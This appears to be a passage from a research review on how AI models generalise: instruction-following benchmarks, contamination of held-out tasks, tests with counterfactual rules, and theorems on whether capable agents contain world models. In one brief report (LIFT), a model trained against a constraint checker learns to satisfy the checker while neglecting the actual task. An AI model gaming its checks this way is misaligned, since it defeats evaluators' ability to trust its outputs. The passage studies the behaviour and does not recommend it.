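Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 per cent each. The constraints and a companion training set, IFTrain, have been public since July 2025, so these scores are weaker evidence than the original ones of how well models follow unseen constraints.

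In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested how far training on IFTrain carries over. The training raised a small model's IFBench score from 27 to 43 per cent, but slightly lowered its scores on two broader tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. The model had learned to satisfy the checking program at the expense of the task. Its typical response shrank from 114 words to about 29, and some responses contained little beyond the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same problem when a model answered a maths question by repeating the required keywords in bold.

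Goldstein and colleagues therefore built a test that also scores whether the response covers the requested content. The model drafts a document, and each constraint applies either to one section or to the whole text. The table gives average scores, where 1 means the response meets every requirement.

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
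| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Most of the constraints are familiar, such as writing in German or using a word three times, so the test is closer to a new combination of conditions than to a new type of task. Models did worse when constraints applied to the whole text, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. Another language model judged whether some of the constraints were met, and it agreed only moderately well with people, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

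*ComplexIF* (November 2026) spreads constraints over several turns of a conversation. It includes a task only if a strong model could satisfy every constraint, which shows that success was possible. It reports that with three constraints, most models keep about a third of their success rate with one. A model that succeeds 41 per cent of the time with one constraint would then succeed about 14 per cent of the time with three. If it met each constraint independently, we would expect only 7 per cent, so the drop doesn't by itself show that combining constraints makes them harder to meet.

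### Why clean held-out types are now hard to find

Even in 2021, researchers excluded held-out tasks from only a small part of training. Tuning FLAN took less than 2 per cent as many steps as pretraining, and Wei and colleagues removed inference questions only from the tuning data. They searched the pretraining text for test questions by looking for shared runs of about 13 words. Many datasets overlapped with it, mostly in background passages, but the overlap didn't seem to raise scores. This kind of search can find copies of a particular question, but it can't establish that the pretraining text contains no inference questions at all. Removing them all would mean finding every example, including those that don't look like inference questions, and then repeating the pretraining.

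The boundaries between types of task are also unclear. Sanh and colleagues note that datasets labelled "commonsense" range from grade-school science to American cultural norms. They held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to natural language inference. The same test question could count as new or familiar depending on how researchers group the datasets.

Training on more types of task leaves fewer to hold out for testing. T0++, Sanh and colleagues' most broadly trained model, generally did better than T0, but it could be tested only on inference and a separate collection of unusual tasks. Companies that sell language models have a strong incentive to train on as many types as they can, and often don't publish the data. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether InstructGPT had already been trained on their test tasks.

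Researchers can still invent tasks, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with constraints, or change the rules of familiar ones. An invented task stays new only until developers train on it or on something similar. If they don't disclose a model's training data, outsiders can't tell when that has happened.

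## Do language models follow a new instruction or recognise a familiar task?

One explanation for success on new types of task is that instruction tuning teaches a model little more than what answers should look like and which existing skill a prompt calls for. For example, two passages followed by a yes-or-no question might be enough to make the model judge how the passages relate. If this is right, a model succeeds on a new task when the task is close to its training data, and the exact meaning of the instruction matters little.

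Researchers have tested this by removing or corrupting the instruction, and by changing the rules of a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong.

### Training on instructions with the meaning removed

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a small T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection by Wang and colleagues, and tested it on the held-out tasks. They altered the training data in two ways:

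- *Simplified definitions* kept only the list of allowed answers for classification tasks, and removed the definition altogether for tasks that require writing. This tests whether the model needs the meaning of the definition.
- *Wrong examples* had the right format but incorrect answers. This tests whether the model needs to learn how questions and answers are connected.

Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those given full definitions. Wrong examples made almost no difference when each task had 50 or fewer training instances, and only a slight one at 200. Even with these changes, tuning could raise the models' score for similarity to reference answers from 22 to about 46.

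However, each experiment left the models another source of information about the task. Models with simplified definitions also received two worked examples, from which they could infer the task, and models trained on wrong examples still received the full definition. The results show that a model can do without either source when it has the other, but not that it uses neither.

On the classification tasks, picking an allowed answer at random was correct 42.6 per cent of the time. The untuned model scored 12.8 per cent, largely because only 27 per cent of its answers were allowed. After tuning on a single instance per task, 97 per cent were allowed and the score was 43 per cent. With 200 instances per task, the score reached 52 per cent. Learning the answer format could account for all of the first 30 points of improvement, but it can't account for the last nine.

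Format also helps explain why T0, the model built by Sanh and colleagues, did so badly on this collection. Only 65 per cent of its classification answers were among those allowed, so its score understated its skills. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed answers, its accuracy rose from 34 to 51 per cent, above the 47 per cent of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction.

Some of Kung and Peng's results suggest that models do follow instructions. Wrong examples in the prompt at test time lowered the scores of all the models. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a wide range of instructions but not on this collection. Simplifying the definitions lowered its score by three points on classification tasks and by ten on writing tasks, which have no list of answers from which to guess the task. They tested no larger models and none trained on human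 feedback.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used a single task, natural language inference, and varied the wording of the prompt. They wrote more than 30 prompts of several kinds.

| Prompt | Example of the added text | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| instructive | asks whether the first passage justifies the second | the reference case |
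| misleading | asks whether the passage is about sport | whether it matters which task the prompt names |
| irrelevant | a remark about cooking stock | whether the prompt has to name a task at all |
| empty | none | whether any added text is needed |

Given a few labelled examples, every model, including GPT-3, did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. Empty prompts usually gave much worse results. But the labelled examples reveal the task, so even a model that understood instructions perfectly might not need them.

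The tests without labelled examples are more informative. The smaller T0 model, with 3 billion parameters, did no better with instructive prompts than with misleading ones. T0++, the version tuned on the most datasets, did best with instructive prompts, but some misleading prompts still worked well. With the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", T0++ answered the inference question correctly 78 per cent of the time, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that followed the prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 per cent.

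This resembles the behaviour of the fine-tuned robots that performed a practised task when commanded to do another, except that T0++'s tuning had not included inference tasks. A pair of passages and a choice between "yes" and "no" may have been enough to cue inference.

The answer words affected the results more than the instructions did. Reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22 points after 32 examples. T0 learned faster when a misleading prompt used "yes" and "no" as answers than when a correct instruction used "cat" and "dog".

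A model could also understand an instruction but fail to follow it. Webson and Pavlick reply that a model that ignored its prompts would do equally well with all of them, whereas misleading and empty prompts often lowered performance. So the prompts influenced the models, though not always through their meaning.

### How soon new tasks improve

If tuning mainly brings out existing skills, it should work quickly. *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this by saving copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model throughout tuning and scoring each copy on held-out tasks. Scores for matching the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 training examples.

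So few examples are too little data to teach a model many new skills from scratch. Most of the held-out tasks can't have had a close match among them, so the early gain probably came from something general, such as giving short answers in the expected form.

He and colleagues also changed the order of the training data. When they grouped the examples by task, the model's error on some held-out tasks dropped suddenly partway through tuning. They used a text encoder to measure how similar each training example was to the test questions. The drops came when the model reached highly similar examples, and training on such examples early improved generalisation. They conclude that the generalisation wasn't truly "zero-shot", the usual term for doing a task without having had examples of it.

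They also argue that similarity between individual examples matters more than the task categories people assign. Holding out a whole category may therefore leave training examples that closely resemble the test questions. But similar examples could help by teaching a skill, by teaching a style of answer, or by showing which skill to use, and a fall in error doesn't show which of these happened.

### The same task under different rules

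Any test on familiar kinds of question is vulnerable to *contamination*, where the training data contain the test questions or their answers. Larger datasets are likely to include more test questions, and larger models can memorise more of them. Changing the rules of a task reduces this problem because memorised answers to the original version are then wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function *f* that gives an answer *y* to a question *x* under conditions *w*:

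$$y = f_w(x)$$

The tests made a counterfactual change to *w*, like locking the door in the six-room building, whereas an ordinary test changes *x*. In base 9, for instance, 35 + 26 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that still adds in base 10 gives 61.

A model might fail because it didn't understand the new conditions, so the researchers added a simpler *comprehension check*. For arithmetic, the model had to say which number comes next in the given base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition when it was told to think step by step.

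| Base | Comprehension check | Addition | Addition after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |

GPT-4 usually passed the check, but its addition was much worse outside base 10. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that familiarity mattered. Worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could often apply the new rule once the prompt showed how.

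The other tests included:

- *Programming*: GPT-4 predicted what a program would do 74 per cent of the time in ordinary Python, but 25 per cent of the time when the positions in a list were numbered from one instead of zero.
- *Compass directions*: it placed objects correctly 98 per cent of the time on an ordinary map, and 9 per cent of the time when all four directions were reversed.
- *Chess*: it judged whether opening moves were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. A bishop can normally move to e2 once the pawn there has advanced, but a knight starting on the bishop's square can't. GPT-4 was less accurate with the altered set-up.
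- *Logic*: when the premises contradicted common sense, accuracy fell only from 99 to 83 per cent.

GPT-4 still did better than chance on most altered tasks, so it wasn't just reciting memorised answers. The gaps between its performance on the original and altered tasks could overstate its reliance on memorisation if the altered tasks are harder, as base 11 may be because it needs an extra digit. They could also understate it, because the web contains examples of base-9 addition and of chess with rearranged pieces, so the altered tasks weren't entirely new.

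*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most leading models, when they couldn't run code, made errors in ordinary base-10 addition by the time the numbers had 20 digits. A mistake with long numbers in base 9 is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the base.

### Has the gap closed?

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a program and a full set of rules for running it, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the familiar ones.

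The version with rare symbols is a useful control because both altered versions require the model to use the supplied rules, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that conflicts with those rules. The first five rows of the table show accuracy on short, human-written programs, and the last row shows accuracy on very long, computer-generated ones.

| Model | Usual symbols | Rare symbols | Swapped symbols |
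|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking step by step | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 32 billion parameters | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69% | 49% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 36 points lower with swapped symbols than with rare ones, which is strong evidence that the symbols' usual meanings interfered. The four models below it in the table did better. These are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no gap on short programs.

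The gap reopened on long programs, where Gemini kept only 38 per cent of its usual accuracy after the swap. It may still have followed the new rules at almost every step, since a model that slipped back to the usual meaning once in every 100 steps on average would get through 100 steps without a slip only 37 per cent of the time. The way the rules were written also mattered. QwQ, a reasoning model, scored 71 per cent with swapped symbols under one formal notation and 7 per cent under another, although it scored 98 per cent with the usual symbols under both.

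A follow-up by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether the models failed because the task required so much tracking. It asked open coding models only whether a program would run or break a rule, and which rule it would break. It also used replacement symbols that each count as a single unit of text, because the earlier ones had made the prompts longer. The models still did especially badly when symbols changed meaning.

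Other recent results also suggest that the gap is smaller in stronger models and larger on harder tasks. Wang and Liu (2026) altered facts instead of rules in *The Table Says Otherwise*. They gave models tables about football, changed details such as players' nationalities, and asked matched questions about the true and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions for simple lookups, but scored 10 points lower on the altered tables when it had to connect tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to reason about dates or compare records. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only five points lower on those hardest questions. The prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so both models might do better with it.

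Smaller models still do much worse when the rules contradict what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 75 to 41 per cent under such rules.

Arithmetic in another base is also still unreliable for some reasoning models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight such models 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. The smallest model solved 8 per cent of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98 per cent within 32 attempts. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain that rise, so the model could apply the rule, but not reliably.

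These tests show that the gap isn't an inherent limit of language models. But none of them repeats all of Wu and colleagues' tasks or includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how large the gap is in those models.

### Can a model do both?

The two explanations can overlap, because a model can follow a new instruction by recombining familiar skills. To add in base 9, for example, it can convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. Each step is a familiar skill, and the instruction determines which skills to use and in what order. A person who had never used base 9 might do the same.

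Wu and colleagues make a similar point about music. Musicians asked for a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key often recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. That takes two steps instead of one, so we should expect more errors even from someone following the instruction. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum, and note that models that did better on the standard tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

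This reply explains moderate drops in accuracy well. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini scored only 2 per cent with swapped symbols, since the model scored 38 per cent with rare symbols, which required the same use of the rules. It also doesn't explain why T0++ answered an inference question when given a prompt about grammar.

### What would count against each explanation

The deflationary explanation predicts that success will depend on similarity to the training data and that wrong answers will tend to follow the usual rule. If a model did equally well with usual, rare and swapped symbols, including in long programs, that would be evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on short programs already count against a strong version of the explanation, because a model that treated "+" as addition would have given the wrong answer.

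If a model understood a new instruction and had the skill to carry it out, but still gave the same answer as before, that would be evidence against the claim that it follows instructions. The grammar prompt provides such evidence only if T0++ could judge grammar.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model is following a new instruction or recognising a familiar task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives sample responses to addition problems in base 7. One correctly adds 66 and 50 to get 146, while another gives 116, the base-10 sum. If most errors are base-10 sums, the usual rule is interfering. If they are mostly scattered slips in carrying or converting, the model is probably attempting the stated rule and executing it badly. Wang and Liu checked explanations by hand and found that many changed answers relied on real-world facts instead of the table, but they left a systematic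 count to future work.

Test results could also count against the view that following an instruction means recombining known skills. Suppose a model gets each of the three steps for base-9 addition right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, it should get about 94 per cent of sums right. A score of 39 per cent would then mean that the model had the skills but didn't combine them as instructed. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent, but the comprehension check only tested whether it could give the next number, not how reliably it could convert between bases.

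## Does success on many goals show that a policy has a model of its environment?

A policy that can achieve many different goals in the same environment seems to need to know how that environment works, much as the pursuing policy in the six-room building has a floor plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. It shows that an agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

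Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues use it specifically to mean an estimate of the probability of every possible transition, with a bound on each estimate's error.

### The environment, the goals and the margin

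The environment has a finite number of states and actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with probability *P*. The agent can observe the whole state, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Suppose the door between the hall and the east room sticks, so that going east from the hall succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the hall. Then *P* is 0.7 for the transition from the hall to the east room.

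A simple goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an either-or goal is a choice of sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. "Reach the east room eventually" has depth one, and "reach the storeroom, then the north room, then the east room" has depth three.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to a given depth, it must satisfy

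$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where δ is the margin. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the same action when it has the same history and goal.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

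To find out what a policy implies about the sticking door, we can start the agent in the west room and do the following:

1. Give it an either-or goal. It can go east on its first move and then get through the sticking door on *at most k* of ten attempts, or go south on its first move and then get through on *more than k* of them.
2. Record the first move, which commits the agent to one side of the goal.
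3. Repeat this for every *k* from 0 to 10, and find the smallest *k* for which the agent goes east.
4. Divide that number by ten to estimate the probability.

The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its best first move depends only on which count is more likely.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | south |
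| 6 | 35% | 65% | south |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | east |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | east |

An optimal agent first goes east at *k* = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exact partly by luck, because ten attempts can only give estimates that are multiples of 0.1.

An agent with a margin of 0.2 must switch at the same point. If it went east at *k* = 6, it would have only 54 per cent of the best possible chance of success, less than the 80 per cent the margin requires. With a margin of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

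For goals of depth *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts give a depth of 21, because each attempt adds two simple goals (go east from the hall, then get a particular result) and the first move adds one. With a margin of 0.2, the error for the sticking door is at most 0.16 with ten attempts and at most 0.05 with 100.

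Deeper goals shrink the error for any margin below one, but the agent can still miss rare events. If a door opens once in a thousand tries, the error bound at 100 attempts is 0.0035, more than three times the true probability, so the agent could treat the door as permanently locked.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model. The building has six rooms and four moves, so there are 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 combinations.

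### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

By contrast, an agent whose goals must all be met on the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. From the hall, going east is the best way to be in the east room one move later, whether the door opens 10 or 90 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can bound a transition probability from just the policy of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals. They consider an environment where every action has the same effect. Every policy is optimal there, so knowing the policy doesn't rule out any value from zero to one for each transition probability.

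"Reach the east room eventually" also has depth one, and the main theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. This makes sense because a walker choosing doors at random would eventually reach every room. Most commands in the maze tests from earlier sections were of this kind, although those tests had time limits.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Real agents tend to do well on some goals and fail completely on others. To test whether the procedure still works for such agents, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained each agent on a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length.

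At every length, the agents failed completely on some goals. The margin that covers all goals was therefore one, which makes the theorem's bound useless. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities, with these average errors:

| Goal-depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
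| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Going deeper than 100 hardly helped, probably because the procedure was already recovering nearly everything the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, so its own estimate of a probability of 0.2 would typically be off by about 0.03.

However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model learned from the random walk. The procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but not that a policy trained by imitation would acquire one.

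Later proofs relax some of the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the paired goals, and allows policies that choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires good performance on every goal, and needs a margin below one half when the policy can act at random. This limit is needed because an agent that flipped a coin for its first move could get at least half the best possible success on every paired goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

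### What partial competence can certify

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we shouldn't expect any agent to be equally competent everywhere. They consider policies that choose actions from the current state and goal alone. If such a policy is less than optimal, they prove that for any proportion below one, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which it falls short of the best possible success rate by more than that proportion. Small shortfalls compound over many steps. For example, an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to complete each step has 37 per cent of that policy's chance of completing 100 steps, and less than 1 per cent of its chance of completing 500.

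Their alternative certifies one transition at a time. For the sticking door, the agent would choose between getting through on exactly *r* of ten attempts and on exactly *r* + 1. An optimal agent chooses the higher number if (*r* + 1)/11 is below the true probability. Here it chooses seven successes over six but not eight over seven, so the probability must lie between 7/11 (0.64) and 8/11 (0.73). The midpoint gives an estimate of 0.68.

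For a certified transition, with *n* attempts and a margin below one half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta P(1-P)\right)$$

This bound is much tighter than that of Richens and colleagues for an agent that is nearly optimal on the goals in question. In one comparison with *n* = 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, while theirs was 5.31. But the term with δ doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, so the new bound can also be looser. For the sticking door with a margin of 0.2 and 100 attempts, it is 0.078, while the older one is 0.051.

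The program also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, because it certifies a transition only if the true probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. Certified transitions therefore have low error partly because of how the program selects them. The method can be used to audit an agent in a known test environment, but not to learn how an unknown environment works.

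Lu and colleagues tested whether certification predicts useful behaviour in a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with explicit learned models, so we can't infer from this result whether policies without such models would behave the same way.

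Outside the certified transitions, behaviour can be misleading about an agent's model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, if an agent goes south at *k* = 8, its choice doesn't show whether its model overestimates how often the door opens or whether it has the right probability but calculates badly.

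In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a related result: an agent that can carry out a set of verbal commands must contain a partial model covering the relevant situations and actions. For example, a robot that reliably picks up uncovered blocks must have information about the effects of grasping them, but it may have none about pouring water.

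### Having the information without planning

These theorems are about information that someone can recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that their result doesn't show how the agent uses that information, or whether it plans.

The paired goals themselves require almost no planning. Cifuentes shows that after the first move an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no deadline and a random walk eventually makes all the attempts. The agent only has to work out which count is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow agents were penalized.

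A policy can learn even this by imitation. Suppose the records contain many random walks from the west room, half of which go east first and half south. A program labels each walk with the paired goals it satisfied. At *k* = 7, 62 per cent of the walks that went east satisfy the goal, as do 38 per cent of those that went south. Eysenbach and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to such policies, and by the same calculation a perfect imitator of the successful walks will go east 62 per cent of the time. It will achieve 85 per cent of the best possible success. An observer could infer from its choices how often the door opens, although the policy has learned only how often successful walks began with each move.

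A lookup table could do even better. The building has 1,440 paired goals, with ten informative values of *k* for each of the 144 combinations. A policy that looked up the best first move for each goal and then walked randomly would perform as well on them as any planner, and the extraction procedure would recover the same model from both.

The theorem usually requires the agent to succeed on *every* goal up to a given depth, which makes the table impractical. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* notes more generally that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but limited memory rules it out in practice. A small network that succeeded across an enormous range of goals would need some compact way to produce the right actions, and a set of transition probabilities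 is an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable argument that the network computes with a model, but it relies on the network's limited size as well as its success.

At the other extreme, success on a single goal gives very little information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is optimal for one reward function. If all environments were equally likely beforehand, learning the policy gives *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With six rooms and four moves, this is 12 bits, but the environment has 120 independent transition probabilities. Storing the policy as a table, with one of four moves for each room, also takes exactly 12 bits.

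### Where a table and a planner still differ

A complete table and a planner can contain the same information about a fixed environment, but they respond differently when the environment changes. Suppose the sticking door gets worse and opens only 20 per cent of the time. Once the planner has data showing this, it can revise one estimate, and its choices change for every goal that involves the door. In the table, the first moves for getting through the door are now wrong for *k* = 2 to *k* = 6, and each must be corrected separately.

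Researchers could test more directly whether a policy uses a model by letting it experience the changed door while it pursues one goal, then checking its choices for other goals that depend on the same door. If those choices change appropriately without further practice, the policy has probably updated something that the goals share.

The theorem can't be used to predict the result, because it assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that perform well across many changes to an environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model, which includes what affects what.

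Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a hall lamp is lit whenever the east door is locked. An agent could pursue every goal in the unchanged building without knowing whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock, but the difference matters once someone disconnects the lamp. So perfect performance on those goals wouldn't guarantee that the agent could cope with such a change.

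### How far existing tests meet this standard

The tests in earlier sections sample far fewer goals than the theorem requires, often ten or fewer per maze or set of tasks. The random environment used by Richens and colleagues has only 20 states and five actions, but testing every transition with 100 attempts each would take about 200,000 paired goals.

Fewer goals are enough if each action always has the same result. One attempt per transition then shows whether it occurs, because any agent with a margin below one must avoid the impossible option. The building would need 144 paired goals instead of 1,440. But a robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, and its cameras show only part of the scene. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the whole state, provided the goals refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as a goal image does,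 the agent may be able to succeed without knowing the underlying environment.

Plain cloning partly succeeded on new start-goal pairs in OGBench, but those goals had depth one, so the theorem gives no useful bound on how much information the policy has about the maze. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on RoboLab is much better evidence of competence, but it covers only ten tasks. At most, it suggests that the model has information about the movements those tasks needed. That is closer to Lu and colleagues' certified pieces of a model than to a complete one.

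Failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks a model, either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model could plan badly, and their procedure might then not recover the model. They suggest applying the procedure to agents that already accept goals in the formal language it uses, since these agents could take the paired goals directly. None of the tests in earlier sections offered a choice between paired goals.
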